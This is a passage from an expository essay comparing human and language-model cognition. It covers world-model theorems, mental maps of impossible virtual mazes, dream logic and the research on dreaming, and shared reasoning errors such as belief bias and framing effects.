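|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent does as well as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 51. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to be competent over the long term, even if it often fails.

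The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The original proof also required the agent to observe everything and to choose without randomness. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed both requirements and showed that less capable agents must also contain a model.

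Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem gives a good reason to doubt that a system could be highly capable in general without a model of its surroundings, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action needs no such model. The theorem also does not establish that today's language models meet its conditions in the real world, where the number of situations is not finite and the rules change. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

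The model need not be fully causal either. Suppose two lamps always come on together when someone presses a switch. An agent that can only press the switch could predict perfectly when both lamps will come on without knowing whether one powers the other. To find out, it would have to unplug one of them.

### Human maps of impossible places

If an inconsistent map shows that a network lacks a world model, the same test should apply to people. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) had volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets walk through a hedge maze containing eight objects. In one version, two invisible "wormholes" moved walkers to another part of the maze and turned their view by 90 degrees. Any accurate drawing of this maze on flat paper would have some paths that cross.

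People learned the impossible maze about as quickly as an ordinary one. The researchers then took people to one object, removed the walls, and asked them to walk straight to another. Someone with a consistent map of the physical positions would have had an average error of zero, while someone relying on the wormhole route would have been off by about 45 degrees. The average error was 37 degrees in the wormhole maze and 4 degrees in the ordinary one.

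The directions people took from A to B and from B to A should have been exactly opposite, but in the wormhole maze they were off by about 75 degrees. Nobody in this experiment noticed anything odd about the space, but one of the 11 people in a second experiment did.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a "labelled graph", a network of places joined by paths with rough lengths and angles, without fitting them into one overall map. Ericson and Warren (2020), in *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, tested four accounts of spatial knowledge and also found support for the labelled graph. Others disagree, and *Metric information in cognitive maps* revisits the wormhole data and considers whether a consistent but distorted map could explain them.

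A newer experiment also suggests that people form a consistent mental map, even when it misrepresents the place they learned. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, put people in two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre and were together larger than the building around them. No one mentioned the overlap. When participants arranged the objects on a map, most produced two ordinary rooms side by side. Their maps matched that possible layout better than the one they had walked through. When they pointed from one object to another, their average error was 45 degrees, compared with 17 for people who had learned ordinary rooms.

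The two groups used different spaces and different tests, so people may use either kind of representation depending on the situation. In both studies, people failed to notice a gross contradiction in their surroundings and still got around well. Muryy and Glennerster (2021) similarly found in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* that people could usually choose the shortest route through impossible mazes, although people in an earlier study had pointed in badly wrong directions.

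The wormhole maze really was inconsistent, whereas Manhattan is not, so studies of ordinary places offer a better comparison with the taxi network. Warren and colleagues review studies in which people's estimates of direction were wrong by 20 to 100 degrees, and the distance from A to B seemed different from the distance from B to A. Yet people handle detours far better than the network trained on shortest routes. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, found that the routes and detours people used most often to reach a target were ones they had not taken while learning the maze. A mental map can therefore be inconsistent and still useful for new journeys.

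### Mistakes about motion and machines

People also have mistaken beliefs about physics. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed students a drawing of a curved tube lying flat and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after it left the tube. The ball goes straight, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Across several such problems, more than half the students, including many who had taken physics courses, made serious mistakes.

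These students could presumably still catch a ball. Fielders can reach a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that it keeps rising steadily in their view. Like the orbit network, they can deal accurately with a path without having a correct law of force. Familiarity also matters, since people in a later study did better when asked about water coming out of a curved hose.

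People also overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, an error Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write step-by-step explanations of how they work. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures they knew how to carry out. One likely cause is that people can see a device's parts and make them work, and mistake this for knowing how the device works.

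None of this shows that people lack causal models. Someone who can't explain a cylinder lock still knows that it needs the right key and that a bent key may jam. But much human understanding is shallow and tied to particular situations, so a single failed explanation or wrong law isn't enough to show that a language model has no world model.

### Local rules and coherent models

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued that evidence from networks such as the Othello player fits a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each work in a limited set of cases, better than a coherent world model. An Othello network might have a rule that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the disc on B4 changes colour, and separate rules for every other part of the board. A person would learn one rule about trapped lines and apply it anywhere. Vafa,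 Chang and colleagues cite two studies that found such collections of rules, one in an Othello network and one in language models doing arithmetic.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a large network has room for thousands of special rules and millions of examples to learn them from. People have few examples and a small working memory, so a short general rule is much more useful to them.

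However, many local rules can add up to an accurate model. The Othello network's rules produced a board that was almost always right, and changing one square of it altered the network's predictions correctly, even on impossible boards. A paper map is also a collection of local facts about which street meets which. It is a good map if those facts agree with one another and are useful for journeys the mapmaker didn't plan for. By that standard, the taxi network trained on shortest routes did badly, and the one trained on random routes did well on detours but badly on consistency. The labelled graph that Warren and colleagues attribute to people would also have mixed results.

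Mitchell's argument is therefore strongest as a prediction that models will fail in unfamiliar cases where a general rule would have worked. It is weaker as a claim that people and models reason in fundamentally different ways, because people also use local rules, and a model can have general methods for some tasks and local rules for others.

### Causal theories and data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that people reason from causal theories, whereas AI systems predict from past data. People can therefore believe something that the available evidence seems to contradict, and then look for new evidence that might show they are right.

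Felin and Holweg's main example is the Wright brothers. Around 1900, the evidence for powered human flight looked poor. Many attempts had failed, some killing the pilot, and respected scientists thought it impossible or very distant. Felin and Holweg suggest that a language model trained on the writing of the time would have agreed. The Wrights instead had a theory of what flight required. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to take measurements that nobody had taken.

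The argument makes an important point about discovery, which is that people can use a causal theory to choose their next experiment but can't use a summary of existing opinion that way. But it assumes that a model can work out nothing beyond the most likely continuation of old texts. The writing of 1900 also contained mechanics, observations of birds and Otto Lilienthal's data from glider flights, from which a capable reasoner might have drawn a different conclusion. Rewarding a model for right answers does not particularly favor the majority view. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was not an average of existing opinions, but it only partly answers the argument, because mathematics does not require physical experiments.

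The Wrights are also an unusually flattering example of human reasoning. Most people in 1900 didn't have a theory of flight, and many of those who did were wrong. Refusing to accept the evidence is as typical of cranks as of inventors. Unlike cranks, the Wrights tested their ideas and changed their designs when the results were bad. A language model without tools can't do this, but an agent can if its harness lets it run the tests.

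Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger when it concerns causes. Observational data often fit several causal explanations equally well, as with the two lamps. Text helps more than most observational data because it includes descriptions of experiments and causal explanations. But to answer a causal question that nobody has investigated, someone eventually has to intervene and see what happens.

### What bodily experience adds

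Some researchers think a genuine world model requires a body, while others think a body reduces the need for detailed models. According to Richens and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, a person crossing a cluttered room doesn't need a complete internal plan of the furniture, because they can look again at every step. A standard language model with only text in its context can't observe the room, so it has to rely on what it has learned and what the text contains.

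Moving around also produces information that watching does not. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in an apparatus where one kitten walked and its movement carried the other in a basket. Both kittens saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to guide its movements by sight, but the passive one did not reach out normally for an approaching surface until it had been free to move around. The people in the virtual mazes also depended on their own movement, because they could see only one object at a time and had to keep track of how far they had walked and turned.

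But it is possible to know the structure of an experience without having had it. People born blind know a good deal about colour, including which colours others regard as similar and why two polar bears are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They must have learned much of this from language. Language models can do something comparable. As Li and colleagues note, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside a text-trained model resembled a standard map of colour space. However, people born blind have rich experience through their other senses, so their knowledge cannot show how much a mind could learn from language alone.

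Bodily experience probably matters most for things people rarely write about, such as what a doctor feels by touch. People seldom describe how hard to grip a wet glass, for example, because everyone already knows. This is a limit of training on text alone and need not apply to every system that uses language. *World Models* describes Dynalang, an agent that learns to predict images and words together and can use written hints when deciding what to do.

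## Dream logic and the text of language models

The taxi network trained on shortest routes predicted good turns but still implied a city that could not exist. Dreams are often inconsistent in a similar way. A dreamer leaves the office by a side door, comes out in their old school, runs for a train and finds that it is also a boat, and none of it seems odd until morning. Dream logic means a sequence in which each step follows plausibly from the last, but the whole is inconsistent and the inconsistency goes unnoticed.

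Several writers have recognised dream logic in the text of language models and concluded that the models work like dreaming brains. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In dreams, each event follows plausibly from the one before, but the whole does not hold together.
2. Text from language models has the same pattern.
3. When two things share such an unusual pattern, the same kind of process probably produces both.
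4. Therefore a language model works in much the same way as a dreaming brain.

### Alexander, Kelly and Fried on the likeness

Scott Alexander compared GPT-2's writing to dreaming a week after OpenAI announced the model, in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Slate Star Codex, February 2019). His main example was the Tolkien-style battle story in which, as Constantin noticed, the morning turned to dusk. GPT-2 got a good deal right, including the presence of Aragorn and Gandalf, the victory of good over evil, and the heroes' solemn speeches. But two large orcs, once beaten, lie "for miles and miles", and a wounded orc is the only uninjured survivor. In a single sentence, Gandalf describes the fight as Middle-earth's final battle and also as the first major one of a new day. Frodo then receives a letter that is inconsistent about whether there is one Ring or two. Alexander calls the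 passage a dream sequence and thinks it resembles one because GPT-2 and the dreaming brain are doing the same thing.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar view after months of making text and pictures with AI almost every day. In *Dreams are the Default for Intelligence* (The Technium, April 2023), Kelly lists three resemblances between dreams and AI systems. Both produce things that the dreamer or user doesn't feel they could have thought of. Both fill in details only when someone looks closely. Both seem realistic for a moment but become surreal as they go on. Kelly suspects that the brain dreams all the time, and that during the day the senses and conscious attention constrain the dream and turn it into perception. On this theory, AI systems would always tend to dream, and developers could only manage that tendency.

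In *Your dreams are generated by chatGPT*, the psychologist Eiko Fried writes that the next step in a dream is rarely bizarre in itself, and that the strangeness shows only when the dream is viewed as a whole. Fried thinks that language models, when they make things up, also keep each step plausible at the expense of the whole. One odd dream prompted the post, which Fried offers as a way to start a discussion.

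The first premise is true of many dreams but not all. Fox, Nijeboer and colleagues (2013), in *Dreaming as mind wandering*, report that between 32 and 71 per cent of dream reports contain something bizarre or impossible, depending on who scores them and how. The rest are fairly realistic. About 20 per cent of reports of waking mind wandering also contain bizarre or fanciful elements.

The third premise is much weaker. Suppose that each new sentence of a story has a 5 per cent chance of contradicting an earlier one. A three-sentence story then has an 86 per cent chance of containing no contradictions, but a 25-sentence story has only a 28 per cent chance. Any process that builds a sequence step by step and sometimes makes mistakes will produce short pieces that are more coherent than long ones. In a common party game, each player adds a sentence to a story after reading only the sentence before.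 The resulting stories are as dreamlike as GPT-2's, although the players are awake. So the pattern by itself is poor evidence of a shared process. The analogy needs an explanation of why the steps go wrong, and whether the reason is the same in both cases.

### Alexander's three explanations

Alexander offers three such accounts, which are easy to run together because the essay moves quickly from one to the next.

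The first is prediction without correction. If the waking brain constantly predicts its sensory input, the senses can correct its errors. During sleep, the predictions continue with little to check them. GPT-2 likewise continues a prompt without checking its story against anything outside the text.

Alexander saw the problem with this explanation. Nobody expects to meet Aragorn and find that he is also their maths teacher, so this would be a terrible prediction with or without input from the senses. A sailor who steers by compass and speed alone, out of sight of land, gets further off course every hour but doesn't start to think the ship is a train. A lack of correction explains why mistakes persist and accumulate, but not why they take this form.

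Dreams are also less isolated from the body and its surroundings than the comparison with language models requires. *Dream engineering*, a 2020 review, describes correspondences between the sleeper's physical body and their body in the dream. Sounds from the bedroom can also appear in the dream.

On the second account, the brain simplifies its model of the world during sleep, and dreams are what this feels like. Alexander took the idea from neuroscientists and admitted that he didn't understand it.

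The third account is that dreams and GPT-2's stories are just what a poor predictor produces. Keeping track of who is present, where they are and what has already happened may be the hardest part of prediction, and so the first to fail. Alexander imagines that the sleeping brain runs at about 5 per cent of its capacity, and that this happened to match the best AI of 2019.

The three accounts imply different things about later models. If the missing senses cause the dreaminess, a text-only model should keep producing dreamlike text however capable it becomes. If simplification causes it, dreamlike text should come from a model that is being revised as it writes, and people do not ordinarily use models that way. If weakness causes it, the dreaminess should fade as models improve.

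### Frontal activity in REM sleep

The most vivid dreams usually come from REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, which returns about every 90 minutes through the night. People woken from it report a dream about 80 per cent of the time. Fox and colleagues combined six brain-imaging studies that compared REM sleep with quiet wakefulness. They found ten clusters of brain tissue that were consistently more active in REM sleep and seven that were consistently less active.

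Five of the seven less active clusters were in the prefrontal cortex, mostly towards the sides and just above the eyes. These areas help people control their thoughts and monitor them for mistakes. The more active clusters included regions involved in memory, scene processing and high-level vision, along with a region of the prefrontal cortex near the midline. Fox and colleagues propose a scale that runs from goal-directed thought through mind wandering to dreaming, with more vivid imagery and less executive control at each stage.

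This pattern fits dream logic well, since a brain that vividly imagines the next scene but hardly monitors the result would produce convincing moments in an impossible story. Domhoff (2023) similarly attributes many oddities of dreaming to "cognitive insufficiencies", which arise because brain regions active in waking life have become relatively inactive.

The evidence comes from only six scanning studies of REM sleep, which is an imperfect stand-in for dreaming because people also dream in other stages. The seven clusters don't include the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region researchers mention most often, although some individual studies found it less active. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of 332 neurological patients, 200 of whom noticed no change in their dreams. Those 200 had damage mainly in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in areas for sensation and movement, so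 dreaming apparently doesn't need either.

The scans are also evidence against Alexander's figure of 5 per cent, because much of the brain is more active in REM sleep than in quiet wakefulness. The weakness is therefore selective. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 was good at generating stories but poor at monitoring them, and it may have been weak at everything.

### Dreams that simplify and dreams that add noise

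The second explanation comes from Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014), in *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*. They regard the brain as a generator of virtual reality. In waking life it generates a scene that accounts for what the senses report, and the errors keep the scene accurate. In REM sleep the generator runs freely. Hobson and colleagues think this is useful because a model of the world should be simple as well as accurate. The mathematics behind their view combines the two aims in a quantity called free energy, which the brain tries to keep low:

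free energy = complexity − accuracy

This is the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and complexity as in the description-length formula that Moskovitz and colleagues applied to habits. During the day, the brain's model becomes more accurate but also more complicated. At night, the brain receives hardly any input to be accurate about, so it can concentrate on simplifying the model.

Alexander objects that simplicity alone is worthless, since the theory that the world is a uniform grey void is extremely simple but false. The objection is fair, but a model can sometimes become simpler without losing anything. Someone who remembers that the bins went out on the 3rd, the 10th, the 17th and the 24th can replace four facts with "every Monday" without any new observations. It is harder to explain why simplifying a model would involve dreaming of a contradiction, such as a train that is also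 a boat. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the brain rehearses situations it may never meet, which would make it readier for new ones. This would explain dreams of unlikely events better than dreams of contradictory ones.

In *The Overfitted Brain*, Hoel (2020) proposes that the strangeness of dreams helps the brain avoid overfitting. In machine learning, a network overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but stops improving, or gets worse, on new ones, like a pupil who has memorised last year's exam paper. Engineers often reduce overfitting by corrupting the training examples, for instance by blanking out parts of a picture, so that the network can't rely on accidental details. Hoel points out that an animal's days are much alike, so its brain should face the same problem, and hypothesises that dreams serve as the corrupted examples.

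Hoel argues that this fits what dreams are like. They contain less detail than waking life and break ordinary categories, as when one person turns into another, but they still form a story. A rival theory is that the brain replays memories in order to store them, but only 1 or 2 per cent of dream reports relate to a particular past event. People who play the video game Tetris for hours, including people with amnesia, dream of distorted fragments of it rather than replays of games they have played.

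Hoel's hypothesis is hard to test in people because preventing dreams tends to disturb sleep as well. If it is right, it undermines the analogy between dreams and model text. A dream would correspond to a distorted training example, but GPT-2's story about the orcs was output, and generating it did not change the network. Reinforcement learning does train models on their own attempts, but it rewards the ones that turn out right, whereas dreams, on Hoel's account, help because they are wrong.

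### How well people think inside a dream

Hobson and colleagues write that logical inference is "virtually impossible" in dreams. They illustrate this with a dream that Hobson wrote down in September 2011. In a large, elegant apartment, a series of couples shot strangers with a rifle on Hobson's orders. He watched with satisfaction, then began to worry about the police. Suddenly he was holding the gun. He noticed that crude screws held it together and reasoned that it would come apart and the pieces would be easier to hide, but he thought the police would surely look under the mattresses.

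That is a good chain of inference, but it involved no thought about the situation as a whole, such as where the apartment was or why these people had to die.

Studies of larger numbers of dreams find the same combination. In *Cognition and metacognition in dreaming and waking* (Kahan and LaBerge, 1996), dreamers and independent judges rated dreams and waking experiences. The ratings did not differ for focused attention, inner commentary, self-reflection, emotion or the sense that something was thwarting one's intentions. Only choice was clearly more common in waking life. *Similarities and differences between dreaming and waking cognition* (Kahan, LaBerge and colleagues, 1997) found that none of the mental abilities it measured was rare in dreams. But when *Dreaming and waking* (Kahan and LaBerge, 2011) also asked how typical and well ordered the events were, dreaming and waking differed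 markedly.

Horton (2017), in *Consciousness across Sleep and Wake*, reviews a distinction that makes sense of these results. Thinking within a dream, such as working out where to hide a gun, is much like waking thought, but thinking about the dream, such as asking whether any of this could be happening, usually fails. People can also fail at this while awake. Almost nobody who walked through the virtual maze with wormholes noticed that the space was impossible.

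In a lucid dream, the sleeper notices that they are dreaming. *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming* (Dresler, Eibl and colleagues, 2014) summarises recordings in which prefrontal areas, including the dorsolateral region, became more active when dreamers became lucid. The researchers also asked ten experienced lucid dreamers to rate their sense of control from 1 to 4 in each of these three states.

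| Self-rating (1 to 4) | Awake | Lucid dream | Ordinary dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sense of control | 2.93 | 2.85 | 2.47 |
| Acting as one freely chooses | 3.10 | 3.33 | 2.21 |
| Planning | 2.81 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Concentration | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Ten people rating themselves from memory provide only weak evidence, and they surprisingly reported concentrating as well in ordinary dreams as when awake. Their ratings for planning stayed low even in lucid dreams, perhaps because dreamers who can fly through a wall have little need to plan. Alexander's first explanation, the lack of sensory correction, cannot be the whole reason people accept absurdities in dreams, because lucid dreamers recognise that they are dreaming even though their senses are nearly as cut off as any other dreamer's.

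### Sleepers who answered sums

Ratings depend on what people remember in the morning. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly, Appel and colleagues tested people's thinking while they were still dreaming. Four laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands studied 36 people. The body is largely paralysed in REM sleep but the eyes can move, so most participants agreed beforehand to signal a number by looking left and right that many times. A young American dreaming about a video game heard "8 minus 6" and within three seconds moved his eyes left and right twice.

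The main results come from 158 questions that the researchers asked sleepers who had signalled that they were in a lucid dream. Four raters judged each response. For comparison, the researchers also counted answers given during REM sleep in which people neither signalled lucidity nor reported it afterwards.

| Questions during REM sleep | Asked | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
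| Lucid dreams, all questions | 158 | 29 | 5 | 28 | 96 |
| Lucid dreams, sums only | 93 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 74 |
| No sign of lucidity | 379 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 366 |

Most questions got no answer. Of the 29 correct answers, 21 came from one Frenchman with narcolepsy, who counted taps on his hand, told words apart and answered yes-or-no questions by moving muscles in his face. The 29 correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of arithmetic than they seem. But the sums had at least four possible answers, and someone guessing among four would get eight or more out of 11 right only about once in 800 tries.

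A missing answer doesn't show that the sleeper couldn't do the sum, because they may not have heard it. One German participant correctly answered "5 minus 2" without being aware of dreaming. Afterwards, the participant thought the question had been "6 minus 3" and was confident only of the answer.

At least sometimes, these sleepers remembered an instruction from before they fell asleep, understood a new question and worked out the answer. But each sum took only one step. Their answers show that individual steps of thought can be sound in a dream, which the first premise already assumes, but not whether a dreamer can keep ten steps consistent.

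### Dream reports and generated dreams

If dreams are sequences of plausible steps, a language model should find dream reports easy to predict. Bertolini, Consoli and Weeds (2025), in *Dreams are more "predictable" than you think*, tested this with about 13,000 reports from DreamBank, an online collection, and a similar number of passages from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

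where t is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower scores therefore mean more predictable text.

The results depended on how the researchers presented the texts. When they joined each collection into one long string, the dreams were harder to predict. The smallest version of GPT-2 scored 31.9 on dreams and 27.4 on Wikipedia, where a higher score means the text was harder to predict. OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, scored 16.5 and 8.7. But when the models processed one text at a time, dreams were easier to predict than Wikipedia for all four sizes of GPT-2. OLMo-1B showed no clear difference, and dreams were still harder for OLMo-7B. The joined dreams may have been harder because each new report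 could come from a different person and decade. The OLMo models, unlike GPT-2, had also trained on some Wikipedia articles.

Dream reports are not unusually surprising as text. This fits Fried's observation that the next step in a dream is rarely bizarre, but it is little evidence about whether the dream as a whole is bizarre, because perplexity averages surprise token by token. "My grandmother, who died years ago, was in the kitchen making soup" describes an impossible event with hardly any unexpected words. Dreamers also use plain, everyday language, which is easier to predict than the names and dates that fill Wikipedia.

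In *Dreaming with ChatGPT*, Berger, King and David (2024) asked five OpenAI models to pretend to be various people, such as "an Indian" or "a Christian", and to generate the dream that person had last night. GPT-4o produced a dream for all 60 requests. Two versions of GPT-3.5 produced 45 and 41 dreams from 60 requests each, and the other two models produced so few that the researchers excluded them. Annotators then checked the dreams against a list of features from the psychology of dreaming.

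| Feature (per cent of generated dreams) | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5, first version | GPT-3.5, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Strong emotion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sudden changes of character, scene or plot | 70 | 56 | 37 |
| Sense that the events are real | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting outside everyday life | 73 | 47 | 44 |
| Conversation | 67 | 51 | 44 |

Real dreams mostly take place in ordinary settings, and up to about 30 per cent of them contain no emotion. GPT-4o's dreams were grander and more emotional. Their low scores for realness are less informative, because people rarely mention in a dream report that the events seemed real. Berger and colleagues also didn't have the annotators score any real dreams, so the comparison relies on other researchers' figures.

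When asked for a dream, GPT-4o wrote something closer to the popular idea of one, although three times in ten it left out the sudden changes that are supposed to distinguish dreams. The request should have made little difference if every text by a language model were a dream. GPT-4o was apparently imitating a genre, so it would be fairer to compare its dreams with ones that people invent while awake.

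### Dream logic in later models

The second premise fits newer models less well than older ones. Fried remarks that ChatGPT improved a great deal within 18 months, and a reader who repeated one of Fried's early tests with a newer system got real references instead of invented ones. These are anecdotes, and false references are a different fault from a story that contradicts itself. Claude's machine-checked proof of 2026 is stronger evidence, because it runs to five pages and every step follows, unlike in dream logic. GPT-5.5 also kept to its users' requests through most of a 90-turn test in which its tools repeatedly failed.

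Capable text-only language models have lost most of the dream logic found in GPT-2's stories, even though they still have no eyes or ears to correct them. Missing senses, the first explanation, are therefore not enough to cause dream logic, which favours Alexander's third explanation. The simplification account doesn't explain the change either, since neither GPT-2 nor its successors revise their weights while writing.

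The word "weak" is imprecise, because developers changed several things at once. One change was longer context, which clearly helps with a novel or a long programming job, since a model can't stay consistent with text it can no longer read. But context length doesn't explain the orcs in the Tolkien story, which is only about 400 words long, while GPT-2 could read 1,024 tokens. When GPT-2 wrote about two Rings, it could still read everything it had written about the battle, but it failed to use that information. It even put the morning and the dusk in the same sentence.

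Even when little else changed, larger models predicted text better, without new senses or tools. In the figures from Bertolini and colleagues, the largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 22.9 on dream reports and 15.5 on Wikipedia, compared with 31.9 and 27.4 for the smallest. Lower perplexity is not the same as a consistent plot, but predicting a story well eventually requires keeping track of details such as how many Rings are in it.

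Later training probably matters too. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, including its mistakes, rather than on existing text, and a response that contradicts itself is less likely to please a reader or reach the right answer. Reasoning models also learn to stop and recheck, which is roughly what a dreamer fails to do. To find out how much each of these contributes, researchers would have to add them one at a time to the same base model and count the contradictions in the long stories it writes.

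Tool use partly restores the case for the first explanation. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message receives correction from outside, much as a waking person does. This helps most on long tasks, where small slips add up. If a model contradicts itself in one sentence in a thousand, a page will almost always be free of contradictions, but a thousand sentences have only a 37 per cent chance of being so. Outside correction is therefore valuable, even though its absence does not by itself produce a dream.

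Outside correction doesn't reliably fix the problem either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agent kept repeating the same useless routine even after its tools returned failure messages. This may resemble a dream in which the sleeper keeps packing the same suitcase.

Kelly would say that language models still have a dreamlike tendency and that developers have only suppressed it. This is difficult to refute, because a tendency that never shows looks the same as one that is gone. The claim would be more convincing if someone found that a model produces a dreamlike draft internally and then corrects it in later processing.

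### Images, feelings and memories of dreams

Even if a model's text matched the plot of a dream perfectly, the two would still differ greatly. According to Fox and colleagues, practically every dream report contains something seen, and about 57 per cent contain something heard. The dreamer is surrounded by a scene and usually feels something about it, whereas GPT-2 produced words about a scene. It could write that Aragorn would never forget this day of horror without there being any horror. A similar plot is no evidence about whether a model experiences anything.

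The comparison is also between two different kinds of text. GPT-2's story is the model's complete output, while a dream report is only what a waking person can describe of a dream they are already forgetting. Konkoly and colleagues could check some reports against recordings, and found that people sometimes misremembered the sum or their answer. The German participant who saw "4 minus 0" in flashing lights and answered it correctly later described it as "4 plus 0".

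Remembering and retelling a dream could make it seem less or more coherent than it was. If someone forgets how they got from the office to the school, their report will contain a jump that the dream did not. But people also tidy up a story as they tell it, and may add a side door between the two places that wasn't in the dream.

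## Reasoning errors that people and models share, and those they do not

One absurd sentence from a language model doesn't prove that it can't reason. A common reply to critics who quote one is that people make mistakes too. Mathematicians publish false proofs and accountants add columns wrongly, but they can still reason. This reply defeats only the argument from a single error, so critics who rely on errors have to say which errors matter and why.

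The reply does not show that people and models are alike, because two things can go wrong for different reasons. Two clocks can both be wrong at noon, one because it runs slow and the other because it has stopped. Errors are evidence of likeness only if people and models make similar ones, on much the same questions and for similar reasons.

### Measuring whether two solvers make the same mistakes

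Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. Two solvers answer the same questions, and the researcher counts how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would happen by chance. If the solvers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

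Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a student and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 questions, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12 questions, three times the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they miss exactly the same questions.

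Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained to recognise objects in pictures. On ordinary photographs, both groups were right about 96 per cent of the time. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the errors of people and networks coincided about as often as chance would predict (κ was close to zero). The networks' errors agreed with one another even more than people's errors did.

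Geirhos and colleagues point out that a high κ, like a matching answer, doesn't prove that two solvers use the same method. A low κ can also mislead. If one solver is always right and another is right on 80 per cent of questions, they will agree on 80 per cent, as chance predicts, so κ is zero. A very strong model may therefore look unlike people only because it makes no mistakes.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

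People often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays. Far fewer accept the argument that all students read, some readers are professors, and therefore some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because the readers in question might not be students. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

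Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new arguments of this kind so that models could not have memorised the answers. They tested people and several models of the period, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on these arguments. Both people and models did better when logic and belief agreed. The particular arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers controlled for validity and believability, which is better evidence of similarity than a similar average score would be.

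People and models matched less closely on a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D but prefer the 3 to the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Realistic rules also helped the models, but they generally scored higher than people and benefited more from the realism.

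Belief bias has since faded in the strongest models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models' accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap reached 46.9 points in one model but was below 2 in the best. These figures measure belief bias only roughly, because the researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, although nobody has beliefs about them. They did not test people on the same arguments.

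### Choices that change with the wording

A framing effect occurs when the wording of a choice changes what people choose. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 per cent when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

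*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on this problem and three others with the same structure, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The models had to answer without reasoning at length. In some runs they could first choose up to four cards with more details, such as costs and timing. The table shows how often they chose the safe option.

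| Model | Gain wording, no cards (%) | Loss wording, no cards (%) | Gap in points, no cards | Gap in points, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
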